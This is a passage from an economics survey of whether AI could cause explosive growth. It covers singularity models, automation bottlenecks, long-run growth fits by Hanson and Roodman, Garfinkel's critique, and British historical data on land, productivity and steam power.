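T is 1/(g₀ × (m − 1)), where g₀ = s·K₀^(m−1) is the initial growth rate of capital. In the example, capital starts at 1 and grows by 25% a year at first, so T is 1/(0.25 × 0.3), or 13.3 years. If capital grew by 2.5% a year at first, T would be 133 years. In the example, the first doubling of capital takes 2.5 years, and each later one takes 19% less time than the last. Output is about 400 times its starting level after 10 years and almost 9 million times after 13. Depreciation of 5% a year delays the singularity only to year 14.9.

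No real economy would reach infinite output, because that would need infinite energy and materials, and factories take time to build. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the example economy would need 5,000 times its initial energy after about 11.5 years, nearly two years before the singularity. The result is useful for showing how growth accelerates before some limit takes hold.

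The form K^γ is a simplified way to model research. In the standard model of research, the growth rate of TFP is proportional to A^(−β) × R^λ, where A is TFP and R is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If R grows steadily, TFP in the long run grows λ/β times as fast, so λ/β corresponds to γ. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this ratio was about 0.32 for the US economy. Erdil and Besiroglu show that a finite-time singularity follows whenever the ratio and the exponent on capital in production add up to more than 1. With a ratio of 0.32, an exponent on capital above 0.68 would be enough.

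It also follows that automating research alone might not be enough. If AI did all the research but production still had an exponent of 0.35, the sum would be 0.67. Trammell and Korinek point out that research could still speed up a great deal for a time. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research might be enough to find ways to automate production.

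Much depends on the ratio λ/β, and estimates vary widely. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 0.6, which accounts for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession. The ratio may be about 5 for semiconductors and may exceed 1 for software, so a loop confined to computing might sustain itself. These industry estimates may be too high, because some of the progress attributed to each industry's researchers came from elsewhere. Virtual researchers might also run short of information that only real economic activity can generate.

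In some theories of growth, research also has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. Experiments may have to be done one after another. Firms may lose interest in inventing if rivals overtake each invention before it has earned back its cost. If either limit is strong enough, automating research alone would not produce explosive growth.

### Automating one task after another

Full automation may come gradually, and the path towards it affects growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation, from textile looms to computers. In their model, the economy has many tasks, all necessary to some degree, and machines take over a growing share. The tasks not yet automated limit how much the automated ones can raise output. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease, in which activities with slow productivity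 growth take up a growing share of spending.

Trammell and Korinek give a simple version. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and suppose a unit of capital does as much as one worker on any of them. If σ between tasks is 0.5, and capital is plentiful enough that people work only on the other tasks, output is:

Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

With unlimited capital, output can rise only to L/(1 − b)², where L is the amount of labour and b is the share of tasks that machines do. This limit is four times L if machines do half the tasks, 100 times L if they do 90% and 10,000 times L if they do 99%. Halving the number of remaining tasks quadruples the limit because each task gets twice as many workers and capital complements those workers better.

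If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the cap rises by 2% a year and output grows at 2% in the long run. With s at 0.25 and δ at 0.05, capital receives only about 28% of income even when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few they still do are essential and labour is scarce. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time with steady growth and a stable capital share. If machines took over more than 10% of the remaining tasks each year, the cap would rise by more than 20% a year, faster than this economy's capital can grow. Machines would then be the scarce input, labour's share would fall towards zero and growth would approach 20%.

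*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies the same reasoning to research, where tasks that resist automation can prevent explosive growth. The economist Matt Clancy explained this version in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose every research task needs 1% more work each year, because ideas get harder to find, and machines take over 1% of the tasks each year. If the displaced researchers retrain for the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets about 1% more people, which offsets the extra difficulty, and technology keeps improving at the same rate. For growth to explode, automation has to speed up or become complete. Clancy makes a stronger claim in *What if we could automate invention?*, that automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete.

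Clancy thinks history supports this. Machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and US growth per person stayed at around 2% a year. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed costly changes around them, while AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance.

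The pace of automation accounts for much of this difference. In the example above, machines took over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, which gave steady growth of 2%. If they took over 1% of the *original* tasks each year and capital kept up, growth would be 2% at first, 4% when half the tasks were left and 20% when a tenth were left. The same kind of bottleneck holds growth down early, but growth rises sharply as the last tasks are automated. Past growth cannot show which path AI will follow, since both look alike while most tasks still need people. Besiroglu's case for the faster path rests on how quickly developers have increased the computing power used to train AI, which is only indirect evidence about how soon machines could do the hardest tasks.

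Newer models also differ on this point. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, hard-to-improve tasks slow growth even though AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Data as the source of automation

Most of these models take the pace of automation as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make it depend on data. In their model, performing a task generates data that make machines better at it, with diminishing returns. Machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people.

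With a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, as a power of time. People keep doing many tasks because computing is too expensive to use on them. Rapid progress in one part of the economy can also delay automation elsewhere. For example, if software companies generate data that mostly help with making more software, machines become so productive there that keeping capital in software is more profitable than using it to automate other work.

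Once people can save and build more capital, however, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can exceed every limit in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. They explain the result with an AK economy in which A depends on output, because output generates data. If A equals Y^ω, with ω above zero, output grows at a rate of at least sY^ω − δ, which rises with output. More output provides both more data and more capital, and each makes the other more useful.

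Nordhaus's scenario assumes that capital is a substitute for labour and that its productivity rises for reasons outside the model. Farboodi and colleagues need neither assumption. In their model, capital and labour can be complements at every moment, and machines still come to dominate because the range of tasks they can do keeps widening. The proof does require that data never lose their value and that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive. If machines' productivity levelled off, the growth rate would level off too, as in an ordinary AK economy. The model shows that complementary tasks cannot by themselves rule out runaway growth, but it leaves out land and energy, so it doesn't show that a physical economy would experience such growth.

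### Is the result a knife edge?

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objected that conclusions of this kind follow almost trivially from the fragile assumption that output is proportional to capital. This holds only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. Economists mostly treat the AK model, which makes this assumption, as a toy, and Hammond saw no reason to expect a real economy to have an exponent of exactly 1.

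One reply is that full automation raises capital's exponent to 1 without any fine tuning. An economy that doubled every input could run two copies of every factory, so only the fixed supply of labour keeps the exponent below 1. If machines replace labour, that limit disappears. With the ideas loop, the exponent can also be well below 1, as low as 0.68 on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. Hammond rejects this last step because he expects the returns to research to fall further, towards zero, unless there is a major breakthrough.

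The edge is also less sharp than it sounds. The table shows the example economy with different exponents and no technological progress.

| Exponent on capital | Output growth at first | Output growth after capital has risen 1,000-fold | Capital at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 1.0% | 3,125 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 6.8% | 9.8 million |
| 0.95 | 19% | 12% | 95 trillion |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | Never |
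| 1.05 | 21% | 32% | Never |

With an exponent of 0.95, growth eventually stops, but only after capital has increased far beyond anything of practical interest. Capital takes about 44 years to rise a thousandfold, compared with 35 years when the exponent is 1. The speed of a takeoff depends much more on whether the exponent is 0.8 or 0.95 than on whether it is 0.95 or 1.

Whether the exponent would be that high depends on which inputs remain fixed after machines replace labour, and land is an obvious candidate. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%, which suggests an exponent of about 0.95 for everything else. They calculate that automation would then raise long-run growth more than tenfold. If TFP grew at 1.3% a year, for instance, long-run growth would rise from 2% to 26% a year.

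If output per unit of capital started at 0.29 and TFP growth stayed at 1.3%, economic growth would start at only 3.3% and take more than 90 years to reach 13%. For a fast takeoff, automation would have to make machines substantially more productive at the outset, as well as remove the need for workers.

Resources that earn a small share of income today could still limit growth later. If σ between land and everything else were 0.5 and land's share of income began at 5%, output could rise at most twentyfold unless new technology reduced the land needed for production. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often well below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over long ones. Shortages may therefore be most severe in a rapid takeoff, when firms have little time to redesign what they make.

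Human labour may also remain necessary because some customers want to be served by people. Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned an average of $17.47 an hour because customers with high incomes were willing to pay for human service. As machines made other goods cheaper, more spending would go to such services, and people's limited time would hold back total output. He expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

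Output could still rise greatly even if some tasks always needed people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if 10% of tasks needed people and σ between tasks were 0.5, unlimited machine work on the rest would raise output 100-fold. If 25% of tasks needed people and σ were only a third, output would still rise eightfold. At 30% growth a year, those increases would take about 18 and 8 years. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how long fast growth must last. Hammond doubts that growth of 30% could last, while Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if world output in even one year is 30% above its previous peak.

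### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could become explosive without the ideas loop if AI workers are cheap enough. From 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of the human brain's computing power, they estimate that the hardware for one AI worker costs around $15,000. An economy that could turn output into workers at that price would grow by 30% a year if it saved 20% of its output and depreciation were negligible. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40% to grow that fast. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and is very sensitive to the brain estimate. If human-level work needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would reduce the saving required.

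They then assess nine reasons why AI that can replace human labour might still not cause explosive growth. The percentages are their own judgements of how likely each reason is to prevent it.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Large gains and rivalry between countries make lasting global limits difficult | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Use of land and energy could grow at least 100-fold | 10–33% |
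| Automation is slow | It would probably take 40 years at most, with the fastest growth near the end | 10–33% |
| Unreliable AI keeps people in important roles | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without it | 1–10% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output show little systematic bias | 10–33% |
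| People prefer human-made goods and services | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not raise growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics limits production | The limits are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

They base their estimate for resources on the long-run history of growth, in which a new bottleneck has appeared about once for every thirtyfold acceleration. This gives a 40% chance of another one before growth rises tenfold. They lower the figure because land and energy are still abundant, and because Chinese output has at times grown by about 15% in a year, half the rate that explosive growth requires. But China could import machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

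Slow automation would prevent explosive growth if it spread the gains over enough years. A 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long delay is implausible, since studies of AI progress suggest a much shorter gap between the first large economic effects and full automation. They think general-purpose robots are the most likely reason they could be wrong, because physical work might need far more data and research than office work.

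Their case against regulation is weaker. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, and cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery and skilled workers from going abroad between the 1780s and 1840s. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, so its failure is poor evidence about whether governments could slow the use of a technology at home, for example by requiring a person to supervise AI in hospitals and courts.

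Even if each objection is unlikely to succeed, nine of them together could make explosive growth improbable. If they were independent, the ranges in the table would give between a 9% and a 57% chance that none of them blocks it. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think that if AI able to do most or all human work arrives, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66%), and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They argue that the objections are correlated. If large numbers of highly capable AI systems proved very good at solving problems, they could find substitutes for scarce materials, automate the remaining tasks and make restrictions more costly to maintain. If the systems proved less useful than assumed in the models, several objections could hold at once.

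## Long-run data: whether growth has sped up in steps or continuously

Growth has sped up enormously before. On the estimates most researchers use, world output took roughly a thousand years to double in the last few millennia BCE, but it doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The theories so far suggest two ways this could have happened. Growth may have jumped whenever economies moved to a new technology, or it may have risen continuously because each addition to people, capital and knowledge brought the next one sooner. Several researchers have tried to decide between these theories by fitting curves to estimates of world output or population over thousands of years, and in some cases a million or more.

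### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described history as a few long stretches of steady exponential growth, which he called modes. He fitted them to 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BC and 2000. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A higher a makes the transition more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual.

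| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world output | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 | 144-fold |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow. The slow change to industry also explains the odd date of 2020. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which in the model is partway through the transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

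Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows and in how much output grows before it arrives. He adds a case from biology, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, some 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy grew. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

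The timing is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, a new mode should have replaced it in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode would probably arrive within a century, though in the December 2000 version of his paper he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

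The three doubling times agree closely, but they depend on the world economy doubling in 6.3 years, which it has never done. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson used the observed 15 years instead, which makes growth under industry about 60 times faster than under farming. Another 60-fold step would bring the doubling time down to three months. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three modes. The four-exponential fit gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years.

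Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. Output rose 37-fold over the following century. The version with four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The version with three modes predicted a 22-fold rise, because its fitted transition to industry came 40 years too late.

### A continuous law

The rival reading began with population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that 2,000 years of population estimates fitted a simple equation, as David Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*:

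growth rate of y = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. Any B above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity after 1/(B × the current growth rate) years. This is the formula for the ideas loop in the previous section, with B in place of m − 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

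The economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation in 1993. A larger population has more ideas, which raise output, and in a farming economy like Hansen and Prescott's the extra output supports more people. Population growth therefore rises with population. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports estimates of B from Kremer's regressions of 1.03 and 1.22.

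With B at 1 and population growing by 1.9% a year, as it did in the 1960s, the singularity would have been a little over 50 years away. But people had fewer children as they became richer. Population more than doubled between the mid-1960s and 2019, so under this law it should have been growing by about 4.4% a year in 2019, but it was growing by only 1.1%.

Roodman applied the law to world output and added depreciation and chance:

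growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

In this model, a shock such as a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth. Roodman's preferred data are 35 estimates of output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one for each decade after 1950. He chose the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made each observation most probable given the one before it. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

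Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity. Three other selections of the data give dates from 2041 to 2073. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model implies a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043.

### How well the law fits

The table compares growth in Roodman's data with the growth his preferred estimates imply at the geometric mean of each period's starting and ending output. Both columns use continuous rates.

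| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.36% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1980 | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1980–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The law gets the overall acceleration right, but its errors come in long runs. Growth was slower than it predicts before 1700, faster for the next 280 years, and slower again after 1980. Chance shocks should be independent of each other, but Roodman's own test rejects independence for these errors. At the level of output in 2019, the law implies growth of 7.1% a year, but the economy grew by 2.9%.

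The 2047 singularity date depends on growth returning immediately to the law's path. If growth instead started from 2.9% in 2019 and accelerated with the same B, the singularity would come in about 2081.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. But the present slowdown is unusually long when measured in doublings of the economy. A comment on the post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled about three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to 3.5%. In Roodman's data, the slow first millennium covered only about 0.6 of a doubling. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a slowdown of nearly three doublings counts heavily against the law, even though it has taken only half a century.

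Hanson's three modes don't explain the slowdown either. In his formula, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new modes' rates, with equal weights in 2020. Growth should therefore have risen from about 5% in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020. The four exponentials have a smaller error, since their last mode grows at 4.6%.

### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured output for most of this history, so researchers multiply estimated population by an assumed income per person. Roodman sets income at $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and makes it rise with population to $467 in 1 CE. Over those ten millennia, population grows 42-fold and income per person grows 17%, so the output series is almost a copy of the population series.

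This way of filling gaps can get even the direction of change wrong. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, inferred ancient incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, incomes were about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and DeLong applied that relationship to the previous million years. Roodman doubts that it held when nearly everyone lived at subsistence. The relationship implies that income rose from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall. DeLong's preferred series also allows for better and more varied goods since 1800, which cuts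 his estimate of income in 1 CE from $404 to $109.

The population figures are not independent of one another either. For most of the period after 10,000 BCE, Kremer, DeLong and Roodman all rely on the same 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For earlier dates, Kremer and Roodman use three rough estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960.

Hanson rejected Deevey's numbers as old speculation and instead used estimates of about 10,000 people 2 million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found problems with both. The 10,000 comes from genetic studies, which measure the breeding population from which people today descend, and that may be much smaller than the number alive at the time. The half million seems to be an arithmetic mistake, because the area and density in the original calculation multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the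 4 million people in Roodman's series for 10,000 BCE, and it would mean no growth over most of the hunting mode. An earlier fit by Hanson, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, gave that mode a doubling time of 130,000 years rather than 224,000. The figures for farming and industry were nearly identical in both fits.

Errors in the ancient data affect Roodman's singularity date less. When he divided the oldest figures by 2.7, and the later ones by progressively less, the date moved from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them instead gave 2043. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction. It does not show whether growth before 1500 was speeding up, because errors at particular dates could change the answer.

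### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) compares Kremer's claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming with the possibility that it jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel found very little support for Kremer's claim. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but almost nothing indicates that this continued an older trend.

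Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He also looked at archaeological series, some of which use radiocarbon dates to track population, and judged the best-grounded data to be weak evidence against continuous acceleration. He thought Kremer's model attributed too much of the growth before modern times to innovation. Overall, he concluded that we know very little about growth in that period.

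In a long reply, Christiano, who proposed the yardstick for slow and fast takeoffs, accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. A calculation with Roodman's population data supports this. Population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in 1 CE was 1.5 times the estimate, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that year.

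But Christiano did not think that discarding the doubtful figures favoured steps. Without them, researchers have to rely on the better data since 1500 and on their prior expectations. Growth since 1500 has risen over several centuries, which three separate exponentials fit badly. The three exponentials also need more parameters than Roodman's law, so a good fit would be weaker evidence for them. He suspected that people favour steps because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that this folklore is about as unreliable as the numbers Garfinkel rejects. He also distrusted the radiocarbon series, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind.

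Roodman, in the comments on Garfinkel's post, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the question is whether B is above zero, since a law with B at 0.55 also ends in a singularity. He added that comparing how well two curves fit requires assumptions about the size of the errors and how they relate to one another, because any curve fits if the error term is loose enough. On the main point, however, he conceded that the economy had become larger by 1820 than his model predicted, and he thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, all of which may now be over.

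Garfinkel replied to Christiano that three neat exponentials are not the only alternative. He thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, beneath a rough ceiling. Such a model is hard to test, but given the state of the data it may also be the most accurate description. There were at most two or three transitions, and people kept usable records only during the last.

### What the two readings imply for AI

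If growth comes in steps, the recent slowdown is a poor guide to whether another step is near, because a new mode, like the small AI sector in the first section, barely affects total output until it is large. In Hanson's illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks raises world growth by less than 0.4% of its previous rate in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than it had in the preceding two million years. AI could start such a mode, but the growth curve doesn't identify which technology would, so Hanson has to argue for computers separately, from how fast they improve and the prospect that they will replace most human labour.

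A step in technology can also look gradual in total output. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He considers this scenario reasonably plausible but thinks it is unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his measure.

The continuous law requires output to feed back into growth, and for most of history it did so through population. The exponents in the previous two sections give a rough idea of how much this mattered. In Hansen and Prescott's farming economy, capital and labour both grow with output and have a combined exponent of 0.7. Adding 0.32 for the ideas loop gives 1.02, just enough for growth to accelerate. Once extra output no longer leads to extra people, labour drops out of the feedback, the sum falls to the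 0.67 of the previous section, and growth settles to a steady rate.

If machines did all the work, labour would in effect grow with output again. With 0.05 allowed for land, the sum would be 1.27, well above its value under farming. On this reading, the history supports a takeoff only if AI can replace people throughout production, and the slowdown since 1980 is to be expected until then. But the farming economy's margin of 0.02 is too small to explain the past with any confidence. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration when one of its key parameters is based on newer data.

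A curve fitted to total output cannot show that this mechanism was at work, because population, capital, knowledge, trade and the size of cities all rose together. Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not necessarily that it will boom. In one of his simulations, natural resources run down as output accelerates, so output collapses to zero instead of exploding. Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), and in the version published in 2001 they interpreted a singularity as a sign of a coming transition or change of regime.

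Davidson draws a more modest conclusion that depends on neither curve. Growth has changed greatly over history, and if we don't trust any model of why, we should give some probability to its changing greatly again. The change from farming to modern growth is enough to support this, and the evidence for that change is good. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, also treats the much faster growth of the last two centuries as beyond dispute, whether it came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode. But an argument from ignorance doesn't show when growth will change, and it allows for a lasting slowdown as readily as a takeoff.

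## Historical episodes: the Industrial Revolution, electrification and East Asia

Estimates of world output are too crude to show why growth sped up, but individual countries left better records. Britain's records can show whether growth rises when a fixed input becomes less important. American factories show how long a better technology takes to raise output, and the fast-growing economies of East Asia show how far capital accumulation can raise output when the technology already exists.

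### English productivity since 1250

Growth accounting needs figures for output and capital, and medieval England left few reliable ones. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, worked from wages and population instead, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. They assume that employers hire workers until one more would add no more to output than the wage. In their simplest version, output needs only land and labour, and the wage is:

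W = (1 − θ)·A·(Z/L)^θ

Here W is the real daily wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is labour and θ is the weight of land in production. More workers on the same land lower the wage, and higher productivity raises it. Anyone who knows θ can therefore work out changes in productivity from wages and population.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate θ from the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s, when landlords were trying to hold wages down with the help of a new law. The comparison gives a θ of 0.70, so halving the population would raise wages by about 62%.

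Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher for the same population. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise even as the population grew.

The full model adds capital, recurring plagues and the effect of wages on population growth. The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions.

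| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, land's weight constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, land's weight free to change after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which the final figure is probably between 3% and 8%. Their estimates vary somewhat with the draft and the assumptions. An earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3% and 6% for the two later periods, and the published version gives the same figures if people worked more days a year over time. In every version, productivity growth begins around 1600, two centuries before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution. Possible causes include printing, wider literacy and overseas trade, but the estimates are not enough to tell which of these was responsible.

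These results don't establish that productivity growth rose in steps rather than continuously, because the model allows it to change only twice and fixes the second change at 1810. The model would show steps even if the acceleration had been smooth. The slow productivity growth that Kremer inferred for the late Middle Ages, about 0.4% a decade, is also within the model's margin of error for the period before 1600.

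### The inference from land rents

The choice between 16% and 5% depends on whether land became less important in production. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had remained as important, so many extra workers should have pushed wages down sharply, and only very fast productivity growth could explain why wages rose. If land had become less important, much slower productivity growth could explain the rise.

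Rents can help to decide between these explanations. In the full model, output is:

Y = A·Z^θ·K^β·L^(1−θ−β)

If owners of land, capital and labour all receive what their last unit adds to output, total rent divided by total wages equals θ/(1 − θ − β). If the number of workers then triples at a constant wage, total wages triple, and the rent on each acre must also triple unless the exponents change. In Britain, rents rose only modestly after 1760, when the data on rents and capital begin, although labour and capital grew very fast. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that θ must have fallen.

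| Exponent | Before industrialisation | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Capital | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Labour | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Doubling capital and labour together raises output by 38% with the earlier exponents and 64% with the later ones. The difference was large enough to determine whether people became richer. Suppose that each decade productivity grows by 5% and the population by 10.4%, its average rate from 1740 to 1860, while capital grows as fast as output. Output per person then falls by about 0.4% a decade with the earlier exponents and rises by a little over 3% with the later ones.

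Population growth also helps explain why English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity was rising. In this model, most of the pressure on wages came from the growing number of workers, who had to share the same land. Friedrich Engels instead blamed capitalists for taking the gains.

The exact exponents deserve some caution because they imply that total rents were more than twice total wages before industrialisation, which is hard to believe. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that land's share of income would have been smaller than θ if land and labour were complements. The direction of change is more certain. If the two were complements and technology had stayed the same, a growing workforce would have raised land's share of income, so the modest rise in rents is even more striking. But imports may be part of the reason rents rose so little. Grain and cotton grown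 on other countries' land would have held English rents down even if production needed as much land as ever.

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum essay that uses these estimates to think about AI, goes further than the research it relies on. It describes rents as close to flat and claims that the move away from land could have produced the observed growth even without other productivity gains. Bouscasse and colleagues need both factors to explain the high output growth of the Industrial Revolution. They write that productivity growth explains it "only partly", and that the falling importance of land also contributed.

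The calculation above shows why. With the exponents of 1860 and no productivity growth, output would have grown by about 5.5% a decade and the population by about 10%, so output per person would have fallen. The productivity index already includes any direct gain from new methods, because it compares what each decade's methods would produce from the same inputs. The essay's claim would hold only if the move to coal had also caused most of the remaining 5%, and nobody has estimated how much of that it caused.

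### Coal before steam

Both works credit steam power with freeing Britain from its dependence on land. Animals need pasture and firewood needs forest, but a steam engine runs on coal. *Explosive growth from substitution* dates this change to around 1800 and says growth exploded soon afterwards, but the historical record of steam power doesn't fit that timing.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how much steam added to British growth. A general purpose technology is one that many industries can use and keep improving, such as steam, electricity or computing. Crafts counted both the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by steam's share of income, and the savings as steam power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for instance, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant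 prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, that saving equalled 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

The table shows steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
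| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock and supplied no more power than water wheels. They were expensive to run until engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Early engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that required 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine. By the mid-nineteenth century, high-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds.

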